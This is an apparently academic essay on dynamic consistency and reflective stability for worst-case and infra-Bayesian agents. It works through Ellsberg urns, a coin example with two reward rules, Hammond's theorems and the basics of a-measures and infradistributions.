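# Dynamic consistency and reflective stability of infra-Bayesian and updateless worst-case agents

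## How a worst-case agent comes to reject its own plan

Decision theory usually describes a rational agent as having one probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Such an agent, called a precise agent here, updates its distribution by Bayes' rule as it learns and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A worst-case agent instead has a set of distributions. It doesn't weight them, and it scores each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Economists have used worst-case agents since the 1980s to model caution about unknown probabilities. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) have used them to model an agent too small to describe the world it lives in.

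A worst-case agent can settle on a plan, learn something that the plan already allowed for, and then prefer to do something else. If it foresees this and can alter itself, it has a motive to do so. Two designs are meant to remove that motive. Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), changes what the agent carries over when it updates its beliefs. Updateless evaluation has the agent choose one complete plan at the outset and follow it whatever it observes. Judging either design requires knowing exactly how the conflict arises, and a single coin toss is enough to produce it.

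### Scoring an option by its worst case

Under risk, an agent is unsure what will happen but knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, contrast this with Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has supplied the probabilities or can calculate them. The agent can still represent what it knows with the set of all distributions compatible with that knowledge. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each distribution represents one member's opinion.

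*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gave the worst-case rule its foundations and remains the standard reference. It opens with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportion. A bet on the right colour pays $100. Many people are indifferent between the colours within each urn, yet prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because if black and red are equally good bets in urn B, each must have probability one half, and then urn B should be as attractive as urn A.

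A credal set fits easily. Suppose the agent thinks that the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on black is then worth $40 at worst, and so is a bet on red, and both lose to the $50 of urn A (treating dollars as utility). In general, for a utility function u and a credal set C, the score of an option f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

and the agent picks the option with the highest score. This is maximin expected utility.

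Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are routine: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that do at least as well in every state. The other two are more important. Under certainty-independence, mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes their order. The usual independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option. Under uncertainty aversion, a random mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either of them. A sixth axiom, which rules out indifference between all options, makes the (closed and convex) set C unique.

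With urn B, an agent can raise its worst case from $40 to $50 by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on red, because it then wins with probability one half however many black balls the urn holds. A worst-case agent often gains by randomizing between two options in this way, while a precise agent never does. This preference for hedging will lead the worst-case agent to reject its own plan.

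Worst-case evaluation is one rule an agent might apply to a credal set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs it with a unanimity rule, under which f is at least as good as g only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The worst-case rule ranks every pair of options, including the many that unanimity leaves unranked, which is convenient for an agent that has to act.

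### Why a small agent might want a credal set

Alignment researchers' interest in worst-case evaluation has more to do with what an agent can represent than with the dislike of unknown odds in the urn examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard theories place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than that environment. A real agent is part of its world. It cannot hold a full description of a world that contains itself, and perhaps cleverer agents, because that hypothesis takes more computation than it has. The agent therefore gives the truth a prior probability of zero, and the usual convergence theorems for Bayesian learning, which assume a prior probability above zero, do not apply.

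This sometimes does very little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner that assumes every sequence of flips comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the learner's estimate of the probability of heads settles on one half, which is wrong about the mechanism but tolerable. If the flips instead come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the face it has just been seeing, but the next run, which is twice as long, shows only the other face.

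A credal set lets the agent describe part of the world without committing to a distribution over the rest. For example, Diffractor and Vanessa consider the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution with that property, regardless of how the remaining bits are distributed. An agent with this hypothesis can exploit the pattern without assuming anything about the other bits. Using the minimum expected utility over the set is cautious, but it also gives the agent a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that minimum.

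A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can identify a function it could never compute. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group of points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single query about a network in which every point is joined to every other is enough to identify the function. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis class people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but the objection shows that a complicated world is not necessarily unlearnable.

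The same essay gives a case in which an agent with precise beliefs loses money on average. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of them, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks his answers have no effect on the facts, considers the bet favourable. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one he has wrong. His expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might select the question finds that any pair of bets has a negative worst case, so it declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by believing that his answer somehow influences the truth. The case therefore shows that a credal set can do well where a natural precise belief does badly, but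 not that every precise belief must do badly.

### What it means to keep to a plan

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers preferences at one moment. An agent that learns something between planning and acting may reject its own plan, and we need four definitions to state this problem precisely.

A policy specifies what to do after every possible observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function from observations to actions, counting the agent's memory as part of what it observes. A policy's guarantee is its lowest expected utility over the agent's original set of hypotheses. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst hypothesis once the agent has fixed its policy. Murphy need not exist, since the name is a way of keeping track of the minimum.

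Dynamic consistency requires that the plan judged best before an observation is still judged best after it. As Asano and Kojima state the condition, if two options f and g differ only when an event A occurs, and the agent ranks f at least as high as g beforehand, it must still do so after learning that A has occurred. Diffractor and Vanessa impose the same condition but start from the ranking after the update. If one continuation looks better than another at that point, the policy containing it must also have looked better before the update.

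Forward-looking evaluation, which economists call consequentialism, means judging options only by what can still happen. If two options have the same results wherever event A holds, they must be equally good once the agent learns A, even if their results differ elsewhere. As Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad*, this evaluation ignores unrealized events, forgone payoffs and past actions.

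An agent that can rewrite itself is reflectively stable if it sees no gain in becoming a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, shows how demanding this condition is using a satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer, which would also clear the threshold, so nothing ensures that it stays a satisficer. By contrast, an agent that values only paperclips builds only successors that value paperclips. Demski and colleagues explain that reflective stability matters for AI because a safeguard present at the start does little good if the system has a motive to remove it later.

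A precise agent that updates by Bayes' rule is both forward-looking and dynamically consistent. Kovach (2015) remarks in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* that Bayes' rule has no obvious counterpart for credal sets. The usual choice is prior-by-prior updating, which applies the rule to every distribution in the set and keeps all the results. The agent then takes the minimum expected utility over the new set. This is forward-looking because conditioning on an event discards everything outside it.

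### A coin and two reward rules

In Diffractor and Vanessa's example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, who then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two reward rules is in force. Under COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the face shown and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

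Two observations and two words give four deterministic policies. For example, always saying "tails" is wrong on heads and right on tails under COPY, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under REVERSE HEADS, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

| Word on heads | Word on tails | Under COPY | Under REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
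| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" has the best guarantee. Saying "tails" on tails helps under COPY and does no harm under REVERSE HEADS, so the only difficult choice is what to say on heads, where the better word under one rule is the worse word under the other.

The agent can do better if it has a source of randomness that it trusts. If it always says "tails" when the coin shows tails, and says "tails" with probability q when the coin shows heads, its expected utility is 1 − q/2 under COPY and 1/4 + q/2 under REVERSE HEADS. The first expression falls as q rises and the second grows, so the minimum is highest where they are equal, at q = 3/4, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.625. No other policy guarantees more, because the two expected utilities of any policy add up to at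 most 1.25, so the smaller is at most 0.625.

The 3/4 mixture assumes that the agent can trust its source of randomness. Diffractor and Vanessa keep to deterministic policies, partly because an agent's random number generator is part of the world and might be biased, insecure or missing. If Murphy could see the agent's random draw before picking the reward rule, the mixture would be worth only 0.4375, less than "tails". Both versions of the example are therefore worth following.

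### After the coin shows heads

The coin lands heads, and the agent updates prior by prior. Both hypotheses gave heads a probability of one half, so the agent keeps both. Under COPY, "heads" now earns 1 and "tails" earns 0. Under REVERSE HEADS, the payoffs are swapped. Each word has a worst-case payoff of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them.

The agent's earlier self preferred saying "tails" on heads. Given "tails" on tails, it ranked "tails" on heads at 0.5 and "heads" on heads at 0.25. Diffractor and Vanessa describe this earlier self as "yelling at you from the sidelines". The agent's later indifference is a mild failure, since "tails" is still among the best options and an agent that broke ties in favour of old plans would carry on as intended. But a small change in the payoffs would break the tie. Suppose REVERSE HEADS gave 0.1 rather than 0 for saying "heads" on heads. Always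 saying "tails" would still have the best deterministic guarantee, 0.5 against 0.3 for its nearest rival. After seeing heads, however, the agent would score "heads" at 0.1 and "tails" at 0, and would abandon its plan.

With trusted randomness, the agent reverses its plan even with the original numbers. On seeing heads, it scores a mixture that says "tails" with probability q at the smaller of 1 − q and q. The planned 3/4 mixture now scores only 0.25, so the agent switches to the best mixture, 50/50, which scores 0.5. This is the same hedge as with urn B, an even split between two hypotheses that look symmetrical. Judged from the start, the switch is a mistake because it lowers the guarantee from 0.625 to 0.5. Saying "tails" on tails and mixing 50/50 on heads yields 0.75 under COPY but only 0.5 under REVERSE HEADS.

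The symmetry appears because prior-by-prior updating discards what the agent could count on if the coin landed tails. That case contributed 0.5 to its expected utility under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, so the original plan leaned towards "tails" in the heads case to make up the difference. The infra-Bayesian remedy is to keep both figures. The original evaluation makes Murphy choose one reward rule for the whole plan, while the updated evaluation lets Murphy choose again after the coin has landed. A precise agent never meets this problem, because its expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and it can maximize each term separately. A worst-case agent maximizes the minimum of such sums, which in general is not the sum of the minimums.

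Two other ways of updating the set would not stop the agent from rejecting its plan here. Kovach describes maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and proposes an intermediate rule that keeps those above a threshold. Both rules answer a fair complaint about prior-by-prior updating, that it treats a hypothesis that all but excluded the evidence as no worse than one that predicted it. But COPY and REVERSE HEADS predicted heads equally well, so both rules keep them both.

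The problem also arises without a contrived pair of reward rules. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent can take a bet that pays 1 if a drawn ball is green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1. Beforehand, a plan to bet on blue wins with probability exactly 2/3, since 60 of the balls are blue or green, while a plan to bet on amber might win with probability as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue. After learning that the ball is not green, it gives amber a probability of at least 1/3 and blue a probability that could be 0. It then bets on amber, against its plan, and this choice involves no randomness or tie.

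### What the earlier self would pay

An agent that understands its own updating knows before the coin lands that it will mix 50/50 on heads, so the policy it will actually follow has a guarantee of 0.5. After tails, the updated agent is indifferent among all mixtures that say "tails" at least half the time, but the guarantee is 0.5 whichever it picks. Suppose the agent can pay for a device that will hold its later self to the 3/4 mixture. A fee charged in every outcome lowers every expected utility by the same amount, so it lowers the guarantee by that amount too. The guarantee is 0.625 minus the fee with the device and 0.5 without it, so the earlier self will pay up to 0.125.

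Siniscalchi's urn gives the same kind of result. He adds a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, so its worst case is 1/2. An agent that foresees its own change of mind takes the safe option, though it would prefer the contingent bet with its later choice fixed on blue. If its utility is linear in the prize, it would pay up to 1/6 to fix that choice. In Siniscalchi's terms, it would be paying for the value of commitment.

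A promise is not enough to bind the agent to its plan. Once the coin has shown heads, the agent scores its plan at 0.25 and the 50/50 mixture at 0.5, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to be released. The later self must be unable or unwilling to undo the binding, and for an agent with access to its own code, the natural choice is to rewrite that code. The failure of dynamic consistency thus becomes a failure of reflective stability, because by its own scoring the agent would gain 0.125 from being built differently.

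The agent could collect the full gain of 0.125 through a patch that fixes one mixture for one coin, a new rule for updating, or a habit of never revising its original plan, so the size of the gain doesn't determine which change it should make. A more drastic proposal is that the agent should replace its credal set with a single distribution.

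## The view that only precise beliefs are stable

On this view, the credal set itself causes the problem. An agent that replaced the set with a single distribution and updated it by Bayes' rule would have no reason to bind its later self, and defenders of the view argue that no milder change removes the problem permanently. The fullest argument comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who asked how an agent should act when it faces several decisions in a row. Hammond derived both the agent's probabilities and a consistent ranking of its options, rather than assuming them.

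### From decision trees to the sure-thing principle

A decision tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something outside its control happens, and every path through it ends in a consequence. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, places three requirements on behaviour in such trees. The agent's behaviour must be defined for every possible finite tree. At each point in a tree, the agent must act as it would if the remaining part were the whole problem. And if two trees make the same consequences available, its behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the decisions come at different points.

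Hammond calls this last requirement consequentialism, but many economists now use that word for forward-looking evaluation, which here is the requirement about the remaining part of a tree. Hammond's consequentialism plays the role of dynamic consistency, since it makes choices along the way agree with a plan chosen at the outset.

The sure-thing principle follows in a few steps. Suppose that an event E may or may not occur. If it occurs, the agent chooses between a and b, and if it doesn't, the agent gets c. Once E has occurred, only the choice between a and b remains, so the agent must choose as if c had never been part of the problem. Now consider another tree, in which the agent chooses before it learns about E. It can have the plan "a if E, otherwise c" or the plan "b if E, otherwise c". The same two plans were available in the original tree, so the agent must make the same choice. Therefore

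(a if E, otherwise c) is at least as good as (b if E, otherwise c) exactly when a is at least as good as b given E.

Since c doesn't appear on the right-hand side, replacing it with something else in both plans cannot change their order. Hammond derives this principle as a theorem, which the statistician Leonard Savage had made an axiom of his theory of subjective probability in 1954. If we replace E with a lottery with known probabilities, the same steps yield the full independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had weakened to allow for hedging.

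Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, also proves the converse. An agent can meet the requirements exactly when its rankings are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. Hammond points out that this excludes the preferences studied in the literature that followed Ellsberg. The further conditions for a precise agent include continuity, which rules out giving one consequence absolute priority over another, and a requirement that a consequence be worth the same in every state. An agent that also meets these conditions has a single probability distribution, gives every possible state a positive probability, and maximizes expected utility.

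The premises are quite persuasive. Hammond describes the requirement about the remaining part of a tree as "almost tautological". When the agent reaches a decision, it faces only the remaining part, and an earlier recommendation has no effect unless the agent acts on it. The 2022 paper borrows an example from Savage to show the problem when the order of choices matters. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, although he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. The worst-case agent with the coin is in a similar position, since it chooses one mixture before the toss and another after it, though the same policies are available both times.

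### An impossible combination

The agent's ranking of the four policies in the coin example violates the sure-thing principle. If the agent will say "tails" on tails, it ranks "tails" on heads (which guarantees 0.5) above "heads" on heads (0.25). If it will say "heads" on tails, the ranking reverses, because "heads" on heads then guarantees 0.25 and "tails" on heads guarantees 0.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. A forward-looking agent must rank the two words the same way in both cases, because the cases differ only in what would have happened on tails. But a dynamically consistent agent must prefer "tails" in one case and "heads" in the other, so no agent can be both. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) states the general result that an agent whose preferences are sensitive to ambiguity must give up either dynamic consistency or forward-looking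 evaluation.

The contradiction depends on dynamic consistency holding in both directions, from the earlier ranking to the later one (the forward half) and from the later ranking to the earlier one (the backward half). *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng 2021) treats the two directions as separate axioms, which together are equivalent to Paolo Ghirardato's 2002 form of dynamic consistency. The agent that is indifferent between the words after heads satisfies the forward half as long as it cannot randomize, but it violates the backward half because it was not indifferent before.

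Prior-by-prior updating preserves the backward half in one special case. Suppose that, after E, an option is worth the same as a sure amount x. Then a plan that gives the option if E occurs and x otherwise is also worth x beforehand. For example, the 50/50 mixture is worth 0.5 after heads, and a plan to mix 50/50 on heads and receive a sure 0.5 on tails is worth 0.5 before the toss. Cheng reports a theorem by Pires (2002) that, for worst-case agents, prior-by-prior updating is the only update rule with this property. The agent becomes inconsistent when the other branch pays more under one hypothesis than under another, as in the original coin example.

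Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, reach a similar conclusion from Savage's axioms. They drop the sure-thing principle, which worst-case agents violate, but keep the other axioms and add dynamic consistency. They find that the agent must still update as a Bayesian. Their result carries more weight because they had some sympathy for the agents it excludes, writing that Ellsberg's choices "seem sensible at a normative level".

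### How far the theorems reach

Both properties must hold for every event. An agent that knows in advance which observations it will make and in what order can have both for that sequence if its credal set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of its distributions over observations with its conditional distributions after each observation.

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, objects that the theorist usually picks the events, rather than the agent. In the standard version of the argument, an agent bets on the colour of a ball and then learns whether the ball is yellow. An agent that thinks it might also learn nothing must plan for three situations instead of two. Its present ranking of two bets is no longer a plan for just one of those situations, so the argument fails. This is a gap in the argument, but it doesn't help the agent in the coin example,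 which knows that it will see the coin.

The theorems also assume that the agent can rank any two options. Under the unanimity rule, which leaves many pairs unranked, a credal set causes no conflict. Suppose two plans differ only if E occurs, and every distribution gives E a positive probability. The shared part of the plans cancels, so their ranking under each distribution depends only on what they do within E, and conditioning on E leaves that ranking unchanged. The distributions therefore agree on a ranking after conditioning if and only if they agreed on it before. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes this link between dynamic consistency and prior-by-prior updating as a kind of folk theorem, which Epstein and Le Breton had already discussed. The conflict therefore comes from taking the minimum, not from holding a set. But the unanimity rule doesn't settle what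 the agent should say on heads, because one word is better under COPY and the other is better under REVERSE HEADS.

*Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker form of dynamic consistency that doesn't imply the full sure-thing principle, but finds that it still excludes Ellsberg's choices. Worst-case agents do satisfy this weaker condition when the news makes their beliefs more precise, as when they learn something about the proportions of the colours in an urn. Learning how the coin landed doesn't make their beliefs more precise, because both reward rules give heads a probability of one half.

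A more basic complaint is that the premises already contain the conclusion. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports, and finds compelling, the economist Mark Machina's objection that these arguments rely on a dynamic version of the separability that non-expected-utility agents reject. The derivation above does this when it uses forward-looking evaluation to remove c from the problem once E has occurred, since a worst-case agent cares about c as a hedge. Hammond usually answers that anything relevant to a choice can go into the description of its consequences. That saves the theorem, but if the payoff on tails is part of what happens on heads, the theorem no longer restricts how the agent ranks the original payoffs. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond writes that the results "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", but that they do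 oblige its critics to explain how an agent should make decisions in sequence.

### Broken plans and sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that critics have not met this obligation. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which counts a choice as rational if the agent doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis that contains no new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its special cases tend to be embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an ambiguity-averse agent should be just as embarrassed by what it does over time.

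The examples in their draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 10. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a higher expected payoff if yellow pays nothing (10/3 against 0), but planning to bet on red does if yellow pays 10 (20/3 against 10/3). After learning that the ball is not yellow, an agent that updates prior by prior prefers black in either case.

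An agent that doesn't foresee this can lose money. Suppose it is offered a free bet that pays 10 on black or yellow. It instead pays a small fee for a bet that pays 10 on yellow and lets it choose between black and red later, because it intends to choose red. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it switches to black. It has paid a fee for a bet it could have had for free. An agent that foresees the switch avoids this loss, but would rather fix its bet on red without learning whether the ball is yellow.

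If the agent can keep to its plan, Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that it heeds sunk costs, which economics teachers warn students against. Suppose it can pay an amount S at the start to raise the yellow payoff from 0 to 10. Paying guarantees 20/3 − S and not paying guarantees 10/3, so the agent pays whenever S is below 10/3. It pays and later bets on red if S = 3, but doesn't pay and later bets on black if S = 4, even though it faces the same later choice in both cases, apart from the money already spent.

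The charge is not quite fair. Subtracting S from every outcome lowers both guarantees equally, so the expense can't affect the choice between black and red, which depends on whether a yellow ball would have paid 10 or 0. The agent isn't trying to recover its money, but it is still responding to something that can no longer happen, which some will find just as objectionable.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also consider a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, who let the agent discard whichever distributions would upset its plan. Under this proposal, at S = 3, an agent that has paid puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3 after learning that the ball is not yellow. An agent that hasn't paid puts it between 0 and 2/3. Both have learned the same fact about the same urn, so their beliefs depend on more than the evidence. This is a serious objection if a credal set is supposed to record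 only what the agent has learned, but less serious if the set is part of a method for choosing policies.

### Refusing a free look at the coin

The coin example is the easiest way to check the charge about information. Suppose that the agent must say "heads" or "tails", may look at the coin first without penalty, and cannot randomize. If it doesn't look, "tails" guarantees 0.5 and "heads" guarantees 0.25, so it says "tails". If it looks and sees tails, it says "tails", which guarantees at least 0.5. If it sees heads, both words have a worst case of 0.

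If it breaks this tie towards "heads", it names whichever face the coin shows, which earns 1 under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. An agent that knows this about itself has a guarantee of 0.25 if it looks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it refuses the free look and would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid it. Looking can lower the guarantee even without a tie. In the variant where saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS, looking lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3.

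An agent with precise beliefs never refuses a free look at the coin. After looking, it picks the word with the highest expected utility given the face it saw, so by its own probabilities it expects to do at least as well as if it had answered without looking.

Galanis proves that, for a broad class of preferences, information never hurts the agent if and only if the backward half of dynamic consistency holds. Galanis also defines a weaker sense in which information keeps some value, where the agent prefers some mixture of more and less information to having less for certain. The coin agent has this preference. Suppose that a device it trusts lets it look with probability 1/4 and otherwise makes it answer without looking. Its expected utility is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 under COPY and 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 under REVERSE HEADS. The agent refuses a guaranteed look but would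 welcome this chance of one, because the device produces the 3/4 mixture that its later self wouldn't choose.

If the agent has its own trusted randomness, its guarantee is 0.5 whether it looks or not. An agent that kept to its plan would raise its guarantee to 0.625 by looking. So when the agent refuses to look, it does so because it expects its later self to use the information badly, not because it objects to information itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree that the refusal serves only as a way to commit oneself, but they still consider it irrational.

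Hill defends worst-case agents differently. An offer of information changes what the agent expects to learn, and Hill argues that this should also change its present beliefs. An agent that adjusts its beliefs this way accepts any free information that doesn't replace other information it was expecting. But in the coin example, the agent would have to revise its hypotheses about the reward rules just because someone had offered to uncover the coin, which is hard to justify.

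### From theorem to forecast

Wanting to bind one's later self can be rational. A player in a game may do it to influence an opponent, and a smoker may flush away the cigarettes because reasoning won't stop a craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept both cases but deny that ambiguity aversion is similar, because an agent constructs its credal set to help it think about uncertainty and can construct something else if it dislikes the results. They expect agents that can plan for every contingency to give up ambiguity aversion once they notice the conflict.

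This view is a claim about what reflection would lead people to believe, but when applied to an AI system that can edit its own code, it is a forecast of what the system will do. The forecast assumes some competence because, as *Preference stability* points out, a less advanced agent may not know which changes to itself would lead to which results. An agent that does know will judge a proposed change by its present goals, which is why the coin agent would pay to be rebuilt.

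*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* gives the forecast a mathematical form. A leader picks a successor, who then faces one of several scenarios, each offering a list of lotteries with known probabilities. The leader's behaviour may depend only on the list in front of it. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice has the same outcome as picking that candidate. The paper proves that only expected utility maximisers, possibly with further utility functions for breaking ties, satisfy both conditions. The key step constructs two succession problems in which the leader sees identical lists, but the candidate who would match the leader's results comes first in one and second in the other, so a leader whose choice depends only on the list must choose wrongly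 in one of them.

The theorem assumes that every lottery has known probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover agents with credal sets. Extending the forecast to them requires combining the agent's wish for a better successor with the results of Hammond and of Epstein and Le Breton. The argument is that the agent will rewrite itself until its plans and its later choices no longer conflict, and since only a precise agent avoids that conflict for every event, the rewriting ends in a precise agent.

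The last step doesn't follow. Only a precise agent is both forward-looking and free of the conflict, but the coin example gives the agent no reason to want a forward-looking successor. The agent wants a successor that carries out its plan. It scores each candidate by the guarantee of the policy that candidate would follow, so two candidates with the same policy get the same score even if their beliefs and reasoning differ.

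An agent that decided to become precise would also have to choose a distribution. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. This is awkward for an agent that adopted a credal set because it had no good grounds for choosing one distribution. A precise successor that considered REVERSE HEADS the more likely rule would carry out the deterministic plan. So would a worst-case agent that kept both hypotheses and, after seeing heads, remembered the payoff it would have received on tails under each.

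## The infra-Bayesian view: keep counting the branch that did not happen

After seeing heads, a worst-case agent can keep to its plan by remembering what it would have earned on tails under each reward rule. Infra-Bayesianism generalizes this into an update rule. The agent keeps all its hypotheses and attaches two numbers to each, a scale and an off-branch value. The scale reflects how strongly the hypothesis predicted the observation. The off-branch value is the expected utility that the hypothesis assigns to the events that the observation ruled out.

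### What a set of distributions leaves out

Suppose hypothesis A assigned an observation a probability of 0.5 and hypothesis B assigned it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating treats the two hypotheses alike afterwards, even though the observation was fifty times as likely under A. An obvious fix is to skip the last step of Bayes' rule, which divides by the probability of the observation. The agent only removes the outcomes that the observation rules out, leaving a total probability of 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. The result is a measure rather than a probability distribution, because its total need not be 1.

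On its own, this makes things worse. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, no option can now be worth more than 0.01 under B, so the minimum will nearly always fall there, and the hypothesis that predicted the evidence badly will determine almost every choice. The calculation still leaves out the expected utility from the other 99% of cases under B, which counted towards B's total when the agent made its plan.

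For example, suppose the agent would have received 0.5 under either hypothesis if the observation had not occurred. It now chooses between option x, which gives 0.4 under A and 0 under B, and option y, which gives 0.1 under A and 1 under B.

| What the agent keeps | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional distributions only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Measures | 0 | 0.01 |
| Measures and off-branch values | 0.45 | 0.30 |

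In the last row, x is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.495 under B, so A is now the worst case. The worst-case values in this row are the guarantees the agent would have computed at the start for plans ending in x and y, so keeping both numbers restores the original preference for x.

Off-branch value doesn't always favour the hypothesis that predicted the evidence better. If the agent would have received nothing without the observation, y wins again, by 0.01 to 0. But y would also have won at the start, because the original guarantee already depended on B. The extra numbers make the agent agree with its earlier self, even if its earlier self gave too much weight to an unlikely hypothesis.

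### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure is a pair (m, b). The measure m equals λμ, where μ is an ordinary probability distribution and λ is a scale of at least 0. The offset b is also at least 0 and holds the off-branch value. If an option has payoff function f, its value under the a-measure is

m(f) + b = λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The "a" stands for "affine", the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant. A set B of a-measures scores an option by its worst member:

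E_B(f) = the infimum, over all (m, b) in B, of m(f) + b.

The infimum is the largest number that no member falls below, and it equals the minimum whenever some member reaches it. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

Two different sets can produce the same scores for all options. Adding averages or limits of a set's existing members never changes an option's lowest value, nor does adding a pair that values every option at least as highly as some existing member does. Diffractor and Vanessa add all of these to each set, so that sets with the same scores become the same set.

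Some of the added pairs contain negative measure. Suppose we take 0.1 of measure away from one state and add 0.1 to the offset. The value of f rises by 0.1 × (1 − f in that state), which is never negative because payoffs don't exceed 1. We may therefore add the new pair even if the state had less than 0.1 of measure. Diffractor and Vanessa call these pairs signed affine measures, or sa-measures, and use them only for this purpose. The scores depend only on the minimal points, which are the members that no such addition can produce from another member. Two closed convex sets with different minimal points always give different scores to at least one option.

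An infradistribution is a nonempty set, completed in this way, whose minimal points contain no negative measure and whose scores change continuously with the payoffs. It must also satisfy

E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1,

where 0 and 1 stand for options that pay that amount in every state. These conditions correspond to the rule that probabilities add up to 1. They put the lowest offset at 0 and the lowest sum of scale and offset at 1, though different members may supply the two minimums. To normalize a set, one subtracts E(0) from every offset and then divides every measure and offset by E(1) − E(0). All members undergo the same shift and the same rescaling, so the ranking of options doesn't change.

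*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory sequence by Brittany Gelb, uses credal sets until its fifth part, where it introduces more general objects. Credal sets are enough to describe hypotheses and to choose a policy at the outset. Updating requires the more general objects, because the update of a credal set is in general not a credal set.

### The same object as a scoring function

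An infradistribution affects the agent's choices only through its scores, so we can also describe it by the function h that maps each option f to its score E(f). This function is monotone, meaning that a higher payoff in some state never lowers the score. It is also concave, meaning that a mixture of two options scores at least as much as the corresponding average of their scores. For example, hedging between black and red in urn B raised the agent's worst case from 0.4 to 0.5. For a precise agent, the mixture always scores exactly the average, so h is linear.

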